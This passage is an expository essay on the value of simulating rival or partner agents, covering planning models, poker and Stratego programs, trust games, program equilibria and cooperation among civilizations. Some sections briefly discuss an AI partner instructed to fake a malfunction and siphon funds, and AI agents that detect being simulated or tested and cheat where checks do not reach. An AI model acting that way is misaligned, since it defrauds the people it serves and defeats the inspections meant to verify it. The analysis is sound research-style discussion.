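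A search also needs many forecasts, about a billion to look five rounds ahead if each side has ten options per round. Emulating a minute of the rival's thought with spiking neurons for each forecast takes about 12 million times as many operations as a small language model needs to read a few thousand words of background. Each extra round multiplies the work by 100, so a planner using the language model could look three rounds further ahead with the same computing power. The emulation is worth running only if it improves the plan by more than those three rounds would.

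### When a better forecast changes the move

In an invented example, the planner can attack or wait. Attacking gains 100 units if the rival withdraws and loses 40 if the rival fights, while waiting gains 30 either way. If p is the chance that the rival withdraws, attacking gains 140p − 40 units on average, which is more than waiting gains when p is above 50%.

| Situation | Model of the rival | Chance it withdraws | Value of attacking | Best move |
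|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival short of fuel | Crude | 45% | 23 | Wait |
| Rival short of fuel | Finer | 60% | 44 | Attack |
| Rival well supplied | Crude | 20% | −12 | Wait |
| Rival well supplied | Finer | 35% | 9 | Wait |

The finer model raises both forecasts by 15 points, but it changes the planner's move only when the rival is short of fuel, and the change gains the planner 14 units. The planner can't know beforehand whether the finer model will raise or lower the forecast. If the crude forecast is 45% and the finer model is equally likely to give 60% or 30%, running it is worth 7 units on average. If the crude forecast is 20% and the finer model is equally likely to give 35% or 5%, running it is worth nothing, because the planner waits in both cases.

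When a small forecasting error is enough to change the planner's choice between two moves, the moves are worth nearly the same. If the true chance is 52%, attacking is worth 32.8 units and waiting is worth 30, so a planner that waits by mistake loses only 2.8. A more detailed model therefore helps much only when the crude forecast is badly wrong.

### Models that agree only where it matters

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. They considered programs that learn a model of their environment and plan with it. A policy π is a rule for choosing moves, and a value function v assigns each state a number for how good it is. To judge a policy, the planner repeatedly updates its value estimates:

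T_π v(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future, and E averages over the policy's moves and the model's forecasts of the next state. A simpler model is value equivalent to the true one, for a set of policies Π and a set of value functions 𝒱, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱,

where T̃ is the same update made with the simpler model. The two models may disagree about everything else.

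Suppose that the rival, when attacked, withdraws north 40% of the time, withdraws south 20% of the time and fights 40% of the time. A simpler model wrongly predicts that it withdraws north 60% of the time and never south. If either withdrawal is worth 100 to the planner and a fight is worth −40, both models give attacking a value of 44. If the planner has an ambush in the south that makes a southern withdrawal worth 150, attacking is worth 54, but the simpler model still gives 44.

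As a planner considers more policies and more ways of valuing states, fewer models are good enough, and in the limit only the true model is. But the set of adequate models shrinks slowly, so a planner can consider several of each without needing a fully detailed model. With 100 states and 5 moves, a model has 49,500 free probabilities. Five policies combined with ten ways of valuing states impose at most 5,000 equations on them, which typically leaves about nine tenths of the degrees of freedom.

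On simple tasks such as finding a way through four rooms, Grimm and colleagues also trained models too small to represent the whole environment. Models fitted to be value equivalent led to better plans than models fitted to predict the next state as accurately as possible, especially when the models were smallest. Grimm and colleagues regard MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with a learned model, as an application of the principle. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that agents' models in general need not capture every aspect of their surroundings.

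### What a capable planner must know

One might hope to plan well with good reflexes and no model at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this is impossible for an agent that can pursue many different long goals. They assume a world with finitely many states, in which the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the probability that a given move in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can query the agent can then work out P with an error of at most

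√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent must commit to one of two goals before it starts, either that a certain move will have a certain result at most k times in a long series of attempts, or that it will have that result more than k times. A competent agent commits to the likelier goal. If there are 100 attempts and the result occurs 35% of the time, the agent's choice switches when k is near 35, so the probability can be estimated from the switching point. For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in this estimate is at most 7 percentage points. In an experiment with a random world of 20 states and 5 moves, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

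A rival's replies are part of how the world responds to a planner's moves. A planner that can achieve many multi-step goals against a rival must therefore have learned roughly how often the rival makes each reply. Banning all predictive models of rivals would rule out competent planners, so a workable ban has to limit how detailed the models can be.

The theorem proves that the agent's choices encode a model, but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the agent uses the model to plan, so it does not show that the planner simulates anybody. It also does not specify how finely the states describe the rival. If they record only the positions of fleets, the theorem guarantees only a model of how fleets move. It does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next move, because such agents need no model. Even a very capable agent may know little about rare events.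 For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the bound in the example above allows an error almost five times as large as the probability.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) derived related results for agents that perform well on average and see only part of their world. Such agents must keep the distinctions that their tasks test, but they need not keep any others. For example, two rivals might look identical today, but their histories show that one withdraws 80% of the time and the other 20%. A planner whose memory lumps them together wins, on average, half of its bets on whether they will withdraw, while one that tells them apart wins 80%. To win these bets, the second planner has to remember which rival it is facing, but it doesn't have to learn what either rival feels.

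*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that choose at random and to worlds that the agent sees imperfectly. The extension requires goals that refer to the hidden states themselves. An agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe can be optimal without knowing the hidden states, and a rival's inner life is hidden in this sense.

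If a goal concerns what people feel, the planner's model has to distinguish their feelings. For example, a civilization that wants the rival's leaders to feel reassured rather than frightened when the war ends has to predict which they will feel. But a model of feelings and their causes can make that prediction without reproducing neurons.

### Coarse plans with local detail

Poker programs had to plan against hidden cards and deceptive opponents with limited computing power, and they managed it by adding detail only where they needed it. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with free bet sizes, has about 10¹⁶¹ points at which a player must decide. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a key part of Libratus, the first AI to beat top professionals at this game. The program first solves a much smaller game, which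 merges similar situations and allows only a few bet sizes, to get a rough plan for the whole game, called a "blueprint". During play, it works out a finer plan for the rest of the game. If an opponent bets $101 and the blueprint includes only a $100 bet, older programs would treat the bet as $100, but the new method calculates a response to $101.

Libratus also improved itself between sessions. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) explains that the program used its opponents' moves to find branches of the game missing from its plan, then worked out strategies for them. This required no model of the people it was playing.

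Coarse models were much better at estimating how good a position was than at choosing moves. In a smaller version of poker, perfect play wins the second player about 37 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A model 0.02% of the size of the full game estimated this at 35. Yet a perfect opponent could beat the model's strategy for the second player by 21 thousandths per hand, so a player using it would lose a game they should win. This suggests using the coarse model to judge distant positions and a finer one to choose the next move.

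Local detail can also do harm if it rests on a false picture of the rival. In one test, Brown and Sandholm merged about 1.3 million situations into 30,000 groups. Against an opponent who exploited its every weakness, the resulting strategy, called the blueprint, did worse than perfect play by 41 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Their best refinement cut this to 9. A simpler refinement, which assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, raised it to 397, though the same assumption worked well in most of the other tests. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) describes a way to avoid this danger. The program plans as though the opponent could choose between facing the blueprint and facing the new plan. If no opponent would gain by choosing the new plan, whatever cards it holds, the new plan cannot be worse than the blueprint.

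A game that Brown and Sandholm call Coin Toss shows how a planner can plan without a model of its particular opponent. One player, the holder, sees how a coin lands, and the other does not. The holder can sell the coin, which gains $0.50 on heads and loses $0.50 on tails, or play. If the holder plays, the other player guesses how the coin landed. The holder loses $1 if the guess is right and gains $1 if it is wrong. If the guesser says heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest, playing is worth as much on average as selling, whichever way the coin landed. The holder therefore averages zero with any strategy, and the guesser needs to know nothing about the holder's psychology.

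If a detailed simulation correctly shows that this holder always sells on heads and plays on tails, guessing tails every time earns the guesser $0.25 a round. But if the holder has since switched to playing on heads and selling on tails, the same guess loses $0.25 a round. Relying on the simulation is profitable only if it is right more than half the time, and the holder gains by making it wrong.

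### Hidden-information games since 2025

More recent programs have extended this approach to games with far more hidden information. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their pieces can move. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually under a million, and analyzes a random few hundred of them. Earlier methods had to consider every position connected by chains of "I know that you know that I know", and there can be 10¹⁸ such positions. Obscuro discards those that matter only deep in the chain, which can fail in theory but seems to work in practice.

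Obscuro runs on ordinary consumer hardware, and extra thinking time helps it less and less. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4% against a copy with a sixteenth, but with 16 seconds it scored 52.3% against a copy with 8. As the gains from more search shrink, a better forecast of the rival becomes relatively more attractive. Zhang and Sandholm suggest using a model of the opponent's behaviour to choose which positions to consider, instead of choosing at random. A behavioural predictor could do this even under a ban on detailed mind simulation.

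In the board wargame Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. A second network learned from those games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Training cost a few thousand dollars. During a match, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from the second network, plays out its candidate moves against each, and adjusts its strategy. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in its play, while Ataraxos did not adapt to him, which a three-time world champion considered a large handicap for the program.

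Some planners may not need even that much computing. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave a language model poker rules written by human experts, with no training on the game and no program to solve it. The rules and the model each played poorly alone, but together they competed with systems that had taken millions of processor-hours to build.

In games like these, the rules are fixed, and in the two-player ones each side's gain is the other's loss. The Coin Toss guarantee doesn't hold where both sides can lose, as in war. Sokota and colleagues also limit their claim to problems for which somebody can build a fast, accurate simulator. A war simulator would have to model weapons, terrain and supplies accurately, but it could represent the fighters by numbers such as the chance that a unit breaks under fire. Planners could estimate these numbers from exercises and past battles. There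 may be no such records for a wholly new kind of war, which makes Tomasik's demand for detail more plausible in that case.

### Predicting a rival from its goals

A rival can also adapt to the planner, so that its past replies no longer predict its future ones. *MetaMind* (2026) argues that world models built for a single agent cannot support strategic planning among several, because each agent adapts to the others, has its own goals and sees only part of the situation. It proposes inferring the other agents' goals and beliefs and forecasting how these will change over several steps.

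A planner can predict a rival by working out what would serve the rival's goals, given its beliefs, and expecting it to do roughly that. The planner can do most of this with its own planning methods, without knowing how the rival thinks. For example, two chess programs that work quite differently will often find the same good move in a position, so either could predict the other by looking for that move.

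*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) builds a model of the other agent's beliefs and goals into a planning tree. The planning agent first uses this model to predict which actions the other agent is likely to choose. It then works out how the other agent's beliefs would change after acting, and what it could itself learn from seeing that action. Finally, it predicts what it would observe if both agents acted, and uses this to choose its own plan.

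The formula that turned Ines's preferences into a probability works here too. If withdrawing is 0.4 better for the rival than fighting, and β is 1, the rival withdraws about 60% of the time. If the planner then cuts the rival's supply line, and this raises the difference to 1.4, the forecast becomes about 80%. The planner can make this forecast without a record of how this rival acts when short of supplies, which a predictor trained only on the rival's past behaviour would need.

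### Errors, bluffs and unknown aims

This method fails when the rival does not do what would serve its aims. Lowering β allows for random mistakes, but not for mistakes that always go the same way. When one side's loss is the other's gain, a planner that fails to foresee a rival's blunder only misses an opportunity. An unforeseen mistake can be much worse when both sides can lose. Suppose a missile test is worth 5 units to the planner, but there is a 1% chance that the rival mistakes it for an attack and starts a war that would lose the planner 1,000. The test then loses 5 units on average. A planner that forecasts from goals alone would give the war no probability, since neither side wants it, and would run the test. Competence at most goals doesn't guarantee good estimates of such rare events either, as the bound of Richens and colleagues shows. The planner could study past false alarms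 and the rival's warning systems, or announce the test in advance. A detailed simulation of the rival's officers might reveal errors that these steps would miss.

Bluffing limits every method of prediction. A good poker player bets on some weak hands at random, so the best forecast is a probability. If the rival uses a physical random number to choose at the last moment, even a perfect copy of its mind made the day before cannot give a better forecast. The planner can often calculate the right probabilities from the structure of the game, as in Coin Toss. It doesn't need to predict the rival's exact move, so it doesn't matter much whether the rival's thinking is computationally irreducible.

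A rival can also hide what it wants. Richens and colleagues note that one can fully recover an agent's goals only by knowing how it would behave in several environments. A rival that fortifies a moon may be preparing to defend it or to attack from it, and the planner may not be able to tell which until the rival moves. The planner can still make a forecast by weighing the possible aims. For example, it might put a 70% chance on the rival wanting the moon and a 30% chance on it mainly wanting to save its fleet. If the rival would withdraw 20% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, the overall chance of withdrawal is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90% = 41%. By the earlier figures, the planner should wait.

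A brain emulation could establish a rival's aims only if the planner had a scan of the rival's brain, which an enemy will not provide. As with Ines, an emulation does not by itself narrow down the possibilities.

Simulating a rival in detail becomes more useful if the rival is an AI and the planner steals a copy of it. Running the copy takes no more computing than the rival's own thinking, and the copy reproduces the rival's habitual errors and its policy for bluffing, though not its random choices. The planner could test a thousand different threats on it. This would be far better than any substitute until the rival discovered the theft and changed its program, but a ban on simulating minds would forbid it if the copy is a mind.

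## Simulating another agent in order to trust it

An agent might give a working copy of itself to a partner, though not to an enemy. An agent that others can simulate may get offers that a stranger would not, so it has a reason to allow inspection. If the agent is a mind, a ban on simulating minds would prevent it from earning trust this way. How much is lost would depend on whether a cruder inspection could earn the same trust.

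### The trust game

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked through a small case. An investor has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company offers an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI is honest, the money earns a profit of $50,000, which the two sides split equally. But the company may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with the investor's gain first, the outcomes are:

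| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Investor trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Investor walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the partner cheats with probability p, the investor gains 25(1 − p) − 100p = 25 − 125p on average by trusting it, which is positive only when p is below 20%. A partner that expects to be trusted gets 150 from cheating and 25 from honesty, so it would cheat. The investor foresees this and walks out, and both get nothing. The investor walks out in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own.

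Now suppose the company shares the AI's source code, and the investor can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI on a sealed-off computer and see what it will do. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulation is always right and that the AI cannot tell it from the real interaction, or at least cannot react to the difference. An investor who runs the simulation will trust the AI if it is honest and walk away if it would cheat, for an average gain of 25(1 − p) − 7 thousand dollars.

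One might expect the partner to be honest every time from then on. But an investor who was sure of that would save the $7,000 and trust blindly, and cheating would pay again. In the equilibrium with simulation, both sides therefore act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. The investor is indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating when

25 − 125p = 25(1 − p) − 7, which gives 100p = 7,

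so the partner cheats 7% of the time. An honest partner gets 25 whether or not the investor simulates. A cheating partner gets 150 if the investor trusts blindly and nothing if the investor simulates. If t is the probability of blind trust, the partner is indifferent when 150t = 25, so the investor trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. On average the investor gains 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, or $16,250, and the partner gains $25,000.

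Simulation makes the deal possible, but the old failure can still happen. If the partner cheats at least 72% of the time, the investor would gain at most 25 × 0.28 = 7 from simulating, before subtracting the 7 it costs, and so walks out without simulating.

### What the simulation is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do when it can learn something before it acts. Kovařík and colleagues define it for simulation as

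VoI = Σ P(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ P(b) · u(a, b),

where b runs over the partner's possible actions, u is the investor's gain, and each maximum is over the investor's actions a. In the first term the investor picks the best response to each b, and in the second the investor has to pick one response for all of them. While the partner cheats less than 20% of the time, the difference is 25(1 − p) − (25 − 125p) = 100p, because simulating saves a loss of 100 whenever the partner would have cheated. At p = 7% the value is exactly 7, which is what the simulation costs.

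This holds in any game of this type. The investor would always simulate if the value of information exceeded the cost, and never if it were lower, so the two must be equal whenever the investor simulates only some of the time.

If the investor lost the ability to simulate, the deal would collapse and the two sides would lose $41,250 between them. Someone who audited the investor's decisions one by one would miss this and conclude that simulation only breaks even, because the gain comes from the partner acting differently when it might be simulated. Comparing forecasts, as in the example of Ines and the job offer, measures how much a simulation improves a decision but leaves out this deterrent effect, so it understates the losses from a ban in dealings that rest on trust.

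If the price of simulation falls, the investor still simulates five times in six. That rate keeps the partner indifferent between cheating and cooperating, and the partner's payoffs don't depend on what the investor pays the programmer. The partner cheats less, though, because its probability of cheating is c/100 when simulation costs c thousand dollars. At $1,000, it would cheat 1% of the time and the investor would gain $23,750 on average. Simulation would never be worth buying above $20,000, because it saves the investor an average of $1,000 for each percentage point of cheating risk, and the investor would rather walk out once that risk exceeds 20%.

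### A check that makes mistakes

Kovařík and colleagues leave unreliable simulation for future work, so the following extension is not theirs. Replace the perfect simulation with a cruder check that never rejects an honest partner, catches a cheat with probability q, and costs c thousand dollars. It might be a behavioural predictor, a set of test cases, or an auditor who reads part of the code. An investor who checks now gains

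25(1 − p) − 100p(1 − q) − c.

Without checking, the investor expects to gain 25 − 125p, where p is the probability that the partner cheats. A check costs c and catches a cheating partner with probability q, and catching one saves the investor 100. The investor does equally well by checking or not checking when 100pq = c, so the partner cheats with probability c/(100q) and the investor expects to gain 25 − 125c/(100q). If the investor checks with probability s, a cheating partner expects 150(1 − sq), which equals the 25 from being honest when sq = 5/6.

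| Check | Cost | Partner cheats | Investor checks | Investor gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect simulation | $7,000 | 7% | 83% | $16,250 |
| Catches 90% of cheats | $7,000 | 7.8% | 93% | about $15,300 |
| Catches 90% of cheats | $1,000 | 1.1% | 93% | about $23,600 |
| Catches 80% of cheats | $1,000 | – | – | 0 |

A check that misses one cheat in ten is slightly worse than a perfect simulation at the same price, but much better if it costs a seventh as much. The investor prefers the crude check whenever c/q is less than the price of the simulation. A coarse model of the partner usually needs far less computing than a detailed one, so in this range a ban on detailed simulation would cost the investor nothing. A few false alarms make little difference. If the $1,000 check also turned away 5% of honest partners, the investor would still gain about $21,900.

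The deal fails when q, the chance that the check catches a cheat, is below 5/6. Even if the investor checked every time, the partner would expect to gain more than 150 × 1/6 = 25 by cheating, which is more than the honest reward. The partner would therefore always cheat, and the investor would walk out. Lowering the price of the check wouldn't help. The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the honest reward to the prize for cheating. With a prize of $1.5 million and the same honest reward, the check would have to catch more than 98% of cheats, and an investor might well need something close to a full simulation.

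The investor can also lower the threshold by requiring a deposit. If the partner loses a deposit of F thousand dollars when caught, the check needs to catch only 125/(150 + F) of cheats, or half of them with a deposit of $100,000. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of cheats together catch 84%, which is just enough without a deposit. Independence is hard to achieve, though, since a trick that fools one coarse check may fool another.

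With human partners, 5/6 may be hard to reach, since digital twins based on interviews did no better than guessing the average choice in games about money and trust, but a human partner can post a deposit. With AI partners, the difficulty is that q isn't a fixed property of the check, because a partner that knows what the check covers can cheat somewhere else. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers the extreme case, in which each side can change what its program does without changing anything the other side observes. It proves that if neither side picks its program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the game without inspection. The paper's example is testing a program on sample inputs, which deters cheating only if the program can't tell a test from the real occasion.

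Detailed simulation also fails if the simulated agent can tell that it is in a simulation, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, and they expect this to become harder to prevent as agents grow more capable. A very faithful copy of the partner in an unconvincing copy of the world could be a worse check on the partner than a coarse model that doesn't need to be fooled.

### When simulation does harm

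Simulation helps in the trust game because the only obstacle to a good deal is doubt about whether one player can be trusted. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in all such games, except some with tied payoffs, simulation that uses few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had without it. In other kinds of games, simulation can leave players better off, worse off or unaffected.

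When one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the side that does it. Suppose two players each choose a whole number, and the simulated player pays $1 if the numbers match and receives $1 if they don't. If simulation is free, the simulator can predict the other player's number, choose the same one, and win $1.

The ability to simulate can also hurt the simulator. In one game the simulator chooses up or down and the other player chooses left or right, with the simulator's gain first:

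| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for the other player whatever the simulator does, so the simulator plays down and gets 2. If the other player knows that the simulator will simulate them before choosing, they effectively move first. They then do better by choosing right, because the simulator's best reply is up, which gives the simulator only 1. When simulation is free, this second equilibrium exists alongside the original. If somebody pays the simulator to simulate, the second equilibrium is the only one.

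In another example, two people can start a business that gives each of them 100. One of them then locks the profits behind a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possible values. The other won't try to guess it, because a wrong guess leads to prison. But if the other can easily simulate the password's owner, they can learn the password and steal the money. The owner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both would gain from a ban on simulation.

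Kovařík and colleagues also describe a game in which the best outcome comes when simulation takes some resources, but not so many that no one uses it. They show that deciding in general whether simulation leads to a better outcome is computationally hard, and they recommend working out its effect in each setting before introducing it. Some uses of simulation between agents therefore count against a ban, while others count in favor of one. Some agents would give something up for a rule that kept their passwords and bargaining limits out of other agents' simulations.

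### Agents that read each other's code

In the trust game only one side can examine the other, but in a program game each side submits a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's code before choosing. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, describes such games as a natural model of how AI agents may deal with each other. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a set of programs in which no side could do better by submitting a different one.

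The usual test is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview about this research, Caspar Oesterheld describes a version in which two strangers each choose between taking $1 and giving the other $3. Taking leaves a player $1 better off whatever the other does, so both take and get $1 each, although they would have got $3 each by both giving.

The simplest program that escapes this result gives if the other program's code is identical to its own and takes otherwise. If both sides submit it, both get $3, and a side that switches to any other program gets at most $1. But one extra space breaks the match. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two communities that wrote slightly different versions would defect against each other.

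A more flexible program would run the other program and copy its choice. Two such programs never finish, because each keeps running the other. Oesterheld (2018) solves this in *Robust program equilibrium* with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running the other program, and otherwise runs it and copies its choice. When two of these meet, each run has probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends after (1 − ε)/ε further runs on average, or 19 when ε is 5%. The innermost program cooperates and each program outside it copies that choice, so both always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

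A side gains nothing by submitting a less cooperative program. If that program gives with probability x, Oesterheld's program gives with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the other side's average gain in dollars is

3[ε + (1 − ε)x] + (1 − x),

which is 1.15 + 1.85x when ε is 5%. Always giving gains $3 and never giving gains $1.15. The small loss to a program that always takes is the price of ending the regress, and a smaller ε reduces it but makes the chains longer.

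If the programs were minds, each side would run 19 minds on average to settle one exchange of three dollars. In the interview, Oesterheld suggests a shortcut that runs no minds. Software that recognized both programs as belonging to this family could draw the length of the chain at random, or determine directly that every program in the chain will cooperate. The shortcut only works if the software can recognize the other program's structure, and a program written by a stranger may not have a recognizable one.

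### Three or more agents

With three players, a program that runs both of the others again risks never finishing, since each run can start two more. At ε = 5%, the expected number of runs nearly doubles at every level, and Cooper and colleagues show that the process ends with a probability of at most ε/(1 − ε), about 5%. They solve this by fixing the depth beforehand. Each program uses a sequence of random numbers to draw its own "time step", then runs the others with the start of the sequence removed, which places them at earlier steps. A program at the first step acts without running the others. The runs therefore always end, and no program can tell from its inputs whether it is real or simulated.

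Many of the runs are duplicates, so a program that stores results needs only one run of each player per step. With three players and ε at 5%, that is 57 runs on average.

These programs can achieve more if they all read the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs can then sustain any possible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure if the others combined to punish it. If each program has only its own random numbers, some of these outcomes are out of reach. In their example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all are honest. A single pirate who defects gets 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate defects three quarters of the time. The other two run simulations that each catch the defection three quarters of the time, but independently, so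 both hire a lawyer only 9 times in 16. The first pirate then averages 10.75, which is better than honesty. If the other two responded by defecting as well, the first pirate would still average 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no program that relies only on simulation can keep all three pirates honest, however accurate the simulations are.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) proves that if agents can jointly simulate their present situation, including the simulations inside it, the game is equivalent to a repeated game with a fixed chance of stopping after each round. This suggests that continuing to do business can substitute for simulation. In the trust game, let δ be the chance that another deal follows each one, and suppose that a cheat never gets another. Honesty then gains the partner 25/(1 − δ) in total and cheating gains 150, so honesty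 pays when δ is at least 5/6. This is the same threshold as before, because the prospect of losing future deals deters the partner as the prospect of simulation did. The investor gets the full $25,000 each time without paying a programmer. This substitute isn't available in a single encounter, or between agents that can never meet.

### Proof instead of simulation

An agent could also reason about another's code without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

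Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although each waits for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, prevents another regress. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove the conditional "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making P true. The system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove the conditional and, by Löb's theorem, P. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it works even if they are written in different programming languages.

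It matters which proof a program looks for. A program that defects only if it can prove that the other will defect, and cooperates otherwise, sounds more generous than FairBot. But by the same argument with the two actions exchanged, two copies of it find a proof of mutual defection and defect. Duclaux and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to settle what happens when this program meets FairBot. FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, so the other program gets the worst result.

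FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with every program, even though it could safely take advantage of them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. No program is best against every opponent, since for any program X somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

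A civilization that used proofs could still deal with others that simulate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how the two kinds of program fare against each other, and Oesterheld gives the argument for a simple case in his interview with Filan. One program searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the other will too. Oesterheld's program either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent, so the first program finds the proof at once and cooperates, and Oesterheld's program does the same. But the simulating side still runs the other's program, so a ban on simulation that bound only one side would not stop every simulation.

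Proving what a mind will do avoids simulating it only if the proof is shorter than the simulation. Duclaux and colleagues remark that simulation and proof are two sides of the same coin, since a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the program does. If a mind's decision is computationally irreducible, the shortest proof of what it will do may be little more than a record of the mind deciding. FairBots avoid this problem because a short argument about their structure shows what they will do.

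The other difficulties are practical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the cooperation result to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, but Barasz and colleagues concede that even a bounded search could take intractably long. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas anyone with the code can run one. Proving things about a brain emulation would presumably be no easier. Proofs also don't settle how to share the gains when there are several ways to cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues leave as an open problem.

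Predicting what a program will do by reading its code has proved hard, even for small programs. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the opponent's code was so unreliable in a 2013 open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that the best entries ignored it. A later tournament gave every program a safe way to simulate its opponent instead. Language models now offer something between analysing code and simulating it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models write programs that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses models as approximate interpreters, to estimate what a program will do without running it. A model used this way is an imperfect check of the kind described above, and it is good enough for the trust game if it catches at least five of every six cheats.

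A complicated mind can also gain trust without others having to predict it, because the player in a program game is separate from the program it submits. The company in the trust game could place the investor's money under a short program that can only invest it and return it. The investor could then verify the program without knowing anything about the company's AI. This works for promises that a short program can carry out, such as payments and transfers, but much less well for promises to use good judgement.

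Whichever method the investor uses, it must be sure that the code it was shown is the code that will run. The company might supply fake code or change the program after sharing it. Kovařík and colleagues list this as a limit on simulation, and Barasz and colleagues say the most artificial assumption behind their proofs is that code is exchanged with perfect reliability. A ban on simulation would not solve this problem, because a short proof about the wrong program is as unhelpful as a detailed simulation of it.

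## Learning about other civilizations

An expanding civilization may also have to plan around agents that have left it no trace. The investor in the trust game could inspect its partner, and an enemy fleet's past moves can be studied, but nobody has found an undisputed sign of another civilization, so a behavioural predictor has no data to learn from. That leaves theory, the history of one planet, and simulation.

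### Reasons to study strangers

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane argues that an extraterrestrial civilization would try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its ultimate goals, since both help with nearly any goal. Information about others helps with both, and the same applies to a civilization that starts on Earth. Long before it meets anyone, it has to decide how fast to expand and how many resources to put into defence, and some of these choices are irreversible. For instance, if most others turned out to value untouched planets, it could offer in a trade to preserve the planets it had left alone, but not those it had already dismantled to build computers.

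The civilization would also want to know how crowded space is. The Fermi paradox is that civilizations could arise in a vast number of places in the universe, yet we see none. One family of answers posits a "Great Filter", a step between dead matter and a spacefaring civilization that almost nothing gets past. Saad suggests using simulations to judge whether that step is in our past or our future. If it is in our past, space is probably empty and defence is a waste of resources. If it is in our future, something destroys nearly every civilization that gets about as far as ours, and a civilization that had only begun to expand would badly want to know what.

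### Cooperating with agents out of reach

Caspar Oesterheld, who also devised the program that runs its opponent and copies the result, gives a stranger reason to learn about other civilizations. His *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues that a civilization can trade with agents it will never meet or hear from.

Suppose one agent wants as little suffering as possible anywhere in the universe, and another, too far away for any signal to reach, wants as much art as possible anywhere. The first can fill an idle star system in its region with art, and the second can prevent some suffering in its own. Suppose, for illustration, that helping takes 3 units of value from the agent that helps and gives the other 20. Neither will ever learn what the other did.

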